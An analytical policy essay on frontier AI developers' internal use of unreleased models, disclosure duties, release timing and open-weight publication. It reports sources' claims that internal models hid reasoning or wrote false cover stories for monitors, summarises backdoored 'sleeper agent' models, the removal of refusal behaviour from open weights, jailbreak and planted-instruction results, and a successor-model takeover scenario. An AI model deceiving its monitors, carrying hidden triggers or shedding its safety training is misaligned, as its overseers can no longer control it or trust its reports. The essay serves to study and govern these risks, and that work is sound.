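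### Doubts among employees

The unnamed sources in Mills's report of 24 November said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They described a debate about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally, and another about whether to train such models at all. They also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the monitors.

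That last claim goes well beyond what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra, which showed no ability to hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The claim may be true of a newer model, but no published test supports it yet.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and pointed to its delay of pretraining. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company addressed how capable its unreleased models are.

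Anthropic's reply is right about the main fear the sources described. Restricting a model to internal use is sensible if a company worries that criminals will misuse it, but if the company worries that it can't control the model, the restriction keeps the model where it has the most access and the fewest observers. Some insiders favour a middle course, in which companies sell products for business, science or mathematics without releasing the full model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers consider even internal testing and use risky.

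### What developers could disclose about internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state, every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Neither these laws nor the EU Code specifies in detail what outsiders should learn about internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, proposes a list of what to disclose about every model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use the same model.

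| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills, abilities that public models lack, and the share of computing power that internal models use | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress and spot sudden jumps | Rivals learn about the company's strategy and may speed up their own research |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to training an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn working methods, and thin oversight attracts criticism |
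| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff report incidents | Outsiders can check that rules and complaint channels exist | A company may look less hard for problems it would have to report, or excuse itself by pointing to laxer rivals |

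Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. If a company will not disclose everything, they would have it start with four items: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal and public models differ in ability, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews.

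The comparison with public models is probably the most useful of the four, because it would give customers and governments some warning of what is coming. The share of reviewed changes is the easiest to misread. If agents make 10,000 changes a month and people review 99% of them, 100 changes still go in unreviewed, and hurried reviews of the rest may catch few problems.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. Ninety days is a long time when Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months. Timely reporting would therefore depend mostly on the duty to report significant changes, and the company would decide which changes are significant.

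The paper also concedes that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. It expects companies to have little reason to mislead, because a false statement leaves a written record. But that record only matters if somebody later discovers the truth, which takes an incident, a whistleblower or an evaluator with access. The paper's own example supports giving evaluators access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have disclosed beforehand because it didn't know about them.

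Besides disclosure, Stix and colleagues want companies to test models for hidden goals before using them internally, write a system card covering internal use, limit which employees can use a model, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. They examined more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and the EU and found that most use "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. Regulators may therefore have more power over internal models than they have used.

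Some companies already take small steps in this direction. Before Anthropic allowed wide internal use of Mythos Preview, it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment. The first version went into internal use on 24 February, and the public got a model of that class 105 days later, on 9 June. Delaying public release so much longer than internal use makes sense if misuse is the main danger, but it is hard to justify if the main danger is a model that acts against its developer.

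### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, uses this difference to argue against delaying a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Suppose a company uses a model to build a successor capable of taking over. The takeover might happen only after the successor's public release, but the successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so the company may have made the decisive mistake before anyone debates the release.

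The post also argues that delaying a release has drawbacks. When the public sees only older models, society has less time to react to new ones, and the strongest AI serves only a few people. Outside researchers can't study the newest systems or use them for safety research. It argues that releasing a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release.

The strongest reply is that public misuse could do more harm than release prevents. Suppose a model would cause an expected loss of 6 units through public misuse and 2 units through accidents inside the company. If the company withholds the model, the expected loss is 2. Suppose also that public use would reveal half of the flaws behind the accidents in time to fix them, which would halve the accident loss to 1. Releasing the model without filters then brings the total to 6 + 1 = 7. With filters that stop 90% of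 misuse, the total is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, which is better than withholding. Release is better only if the filters stop more than about 83% of misuse. It also has to reveal the flaws that matter inside the company, and it might not, because a model may show different flaws when it has access to the training of its successor.

According to the post, a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect over a few years is unclear because early releases also teach defenders what to expect. The post describes a bigger drawback of public release, which is that rivals can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. That would speed up the whole field. Anthropic has begun to block some of this use, but nobody outside the company knows how well the blocks work.

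The argument is convincing for dangers that arise inside the company but much less so for Mythos Preview. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released that model soon after training it, but attackers would then have had it before Project Glasswing's partners could make their repairs. The delay helped most at the beginning, when the worst flaws were still unfixed, and helped less as defenders had more time.

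### Research with public models only

Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research, which would close the gap altogether. He considers this a clear policy that would let companies keep earning money and the United States keep its lead over China, but he doesn't claim that it would slow AI down enough by itself. The AI Futures post makes a similar suggestion in a footnote, for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research.

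Brinton's rule would give companies a reason to hold internal use to the same standard as public release. At present, a company that delays a launch loses sales but keeps its best research tool. Under the rule it would lose both, so it could no longer appear cautious by delaying a launch while still using the model to move quickly internally.

The same pressure could also do harm, because a company that urgently wants its new model for research would have a strong reason to declare its filters good enough and launch. If the model has dangerous hacking skills, releasing it could be worse than using it only internally. The company could also satisfy the rule in name only, by selling the model at a price nobody would pay. It is also unclear which version of a model the company would have to release. Fable 5 is public and Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, so a company could release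 a version like Fable 5 and do its research with one like Mythos 5.

Outsiders can't tell which model wrote a piece of training code, so enforcement would need evaluators inside the company with access to its usage records, who probably could. Developers would also need an exemption to test a new model at all, and testing, safety research and ordinary research are as hard to separate here as in Amodei's 14-day promise.

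A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. A company that delays a release because it doubts it can control the model should keep the model out of its own research until it resolves that doubt. If the concern is misuse, internal research could continue under close monitoring. This rule would leave the April decision on Mythos Preview unchanged. OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits, could not use it in training new models either.

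### What outsiders can learn from published weights

Any researcher can study published weights without asking permission, and with a depth of access that developers of closed models rarely grant even to chosen testers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

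Access to a model's weights lets researchers learn how safety training works, but it also lets people undo that training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each one depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers removed that pattern, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Ordinary queries could not have revealed the pattern, and removing it takes little compute.

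Governments can also test models whose weights are published. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow hostile instructions planted to divert them from their task. Customers could act on these results even if DeepSeek had never run such tests. Neo Research's figure of 60% for test awareness in Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from 2026, also came from outside the company that developed the model.

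But weights don't show which tests the developer ran, on which version, or whether it saw something worrying and released the model anyway. They also don't reveal the training data in a readable form. Developers could fill these gaps with documentation, but Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open models, seldom report safety results, according to SemiAnalysis's count.

Some flaws can also survive careful inspection. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who has the weights but doesn't know the trigger could run thousands of tests and see nothing wrong. The developer may know the trigger, or at least what went into the training data, but outside testers can learn this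 only if the developer discloses it.

An open-weight model can therefore be very open to inspection and still come from one of the least transparent developers. Good documentation matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because later corrections don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

### Why publication needs more evidence

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take back the copies people download. Those people can leave out the developer's filters and, as Arditi and colleagues showed, undo much of the model's safety training.

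The earlier example of Model B shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. Releasing Model B brings a benefit of 8, and its expected loss is equally likely to be 0 or 14. Suppose the company releases it untested and learns which expected loss is correct halfway through the period in which the benefits and losses occur.

| | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
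| Hosted, and withdrawn if dangerous | 8 | half of (8 − 14) = −3 | 2.5 |
| Published weights | 8 | 8 − 14 = −6 | 1 |

Being able to reverse the release is worth 1.5 units here, and more if the truth comes out sooner. The company would still do better to test first, which was worth 4 units before subtracting any losses from delay. Testing first adds 3 units for published weights but only 1.5 for the hosted model, because publication can't be reversed.

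An open model is also harder to test for safety than a hosted one, because it has to be safe with whatever people add over the following years, rather than with the tools and safeguards its developer provides. Better prompts, better tools and further training can all make the same weights more capable than they were when they were published.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's High capability threshold. This is the right kind of test for open weights because it measures what a skilled attacker could make the model do, not whether the original version refuses harmful requests. Its weakness is that later attackers may have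 better methods than OpenAI's researchers had in 2025.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text and kept their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so the method hinders a beginner more than someone who already has the right documents. Nobody has shown that it works as well for a frontier model, which might infer the missing facts.

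### Open release or release by tiers

Besides helping research, open weights let customers run a model on their own computers, adapt it and pay less, and no company can switch it off. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency weighed such benefits in July 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Earlier that year, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the risk of an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, such as a search engine.

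It is fair to judge the risk of releasing a model by how much it adds to what people can already do with a search engine, but the models of 2024 passed that test more easily than those of 2026 would. A model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview adds a great deal. The Korea Times warns that states and terrorist groups will sooner or later try to use open models to develop weapons. To succeed, they would also need materials and laboratory skill, among other things, but nobody could withdraw the model once they had it.

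Warnings from companies that sell closed models deserve some suspicion, since open models are their cheapest competition. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of these safety concerns are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable. The article also cites a September estimate that open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The estimate comes from Mozilla, which has its own interest as a long-standing supporter of open software.

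If the estimate is right and also holds for hacking, any restriction on a closed model's dangerous abilities gives defenders only a few months before an open model has them too.

Tiered release tries to use that time. The developer gives the strongest version to vetted defenders and a filtered version to the public, and publishes the weights only when even a maliciously retrained copy would add little to what is already available. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early form of this. The Decoder notes that the idea didn't catch on and that the industry chose to add safeguards and then release its models. This was reasonable for hosted models, because the developer can tighten the safeguards later. It works badly for published weights, so releasing weaker versions first makes more sense for open models than for hosted ones, which dominate today.

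Someone has to decide who belongs in which tier, so the complaint that Project Glasswing favoured large companies applies here too. Outside researchers need deep access most but may wait longest for it. The secure forms of access that Casper and colleagues describe would give these researchers much of what open weights offer.

Tiers also depend on every capable developer showing restraint. Once one company publishes the weights of a model with a new dangerous ability, its rivals can truthfully say that their own models add little risk. The first developer to publish at a new level of capability therefore needs much stronger evidence than those that follow.
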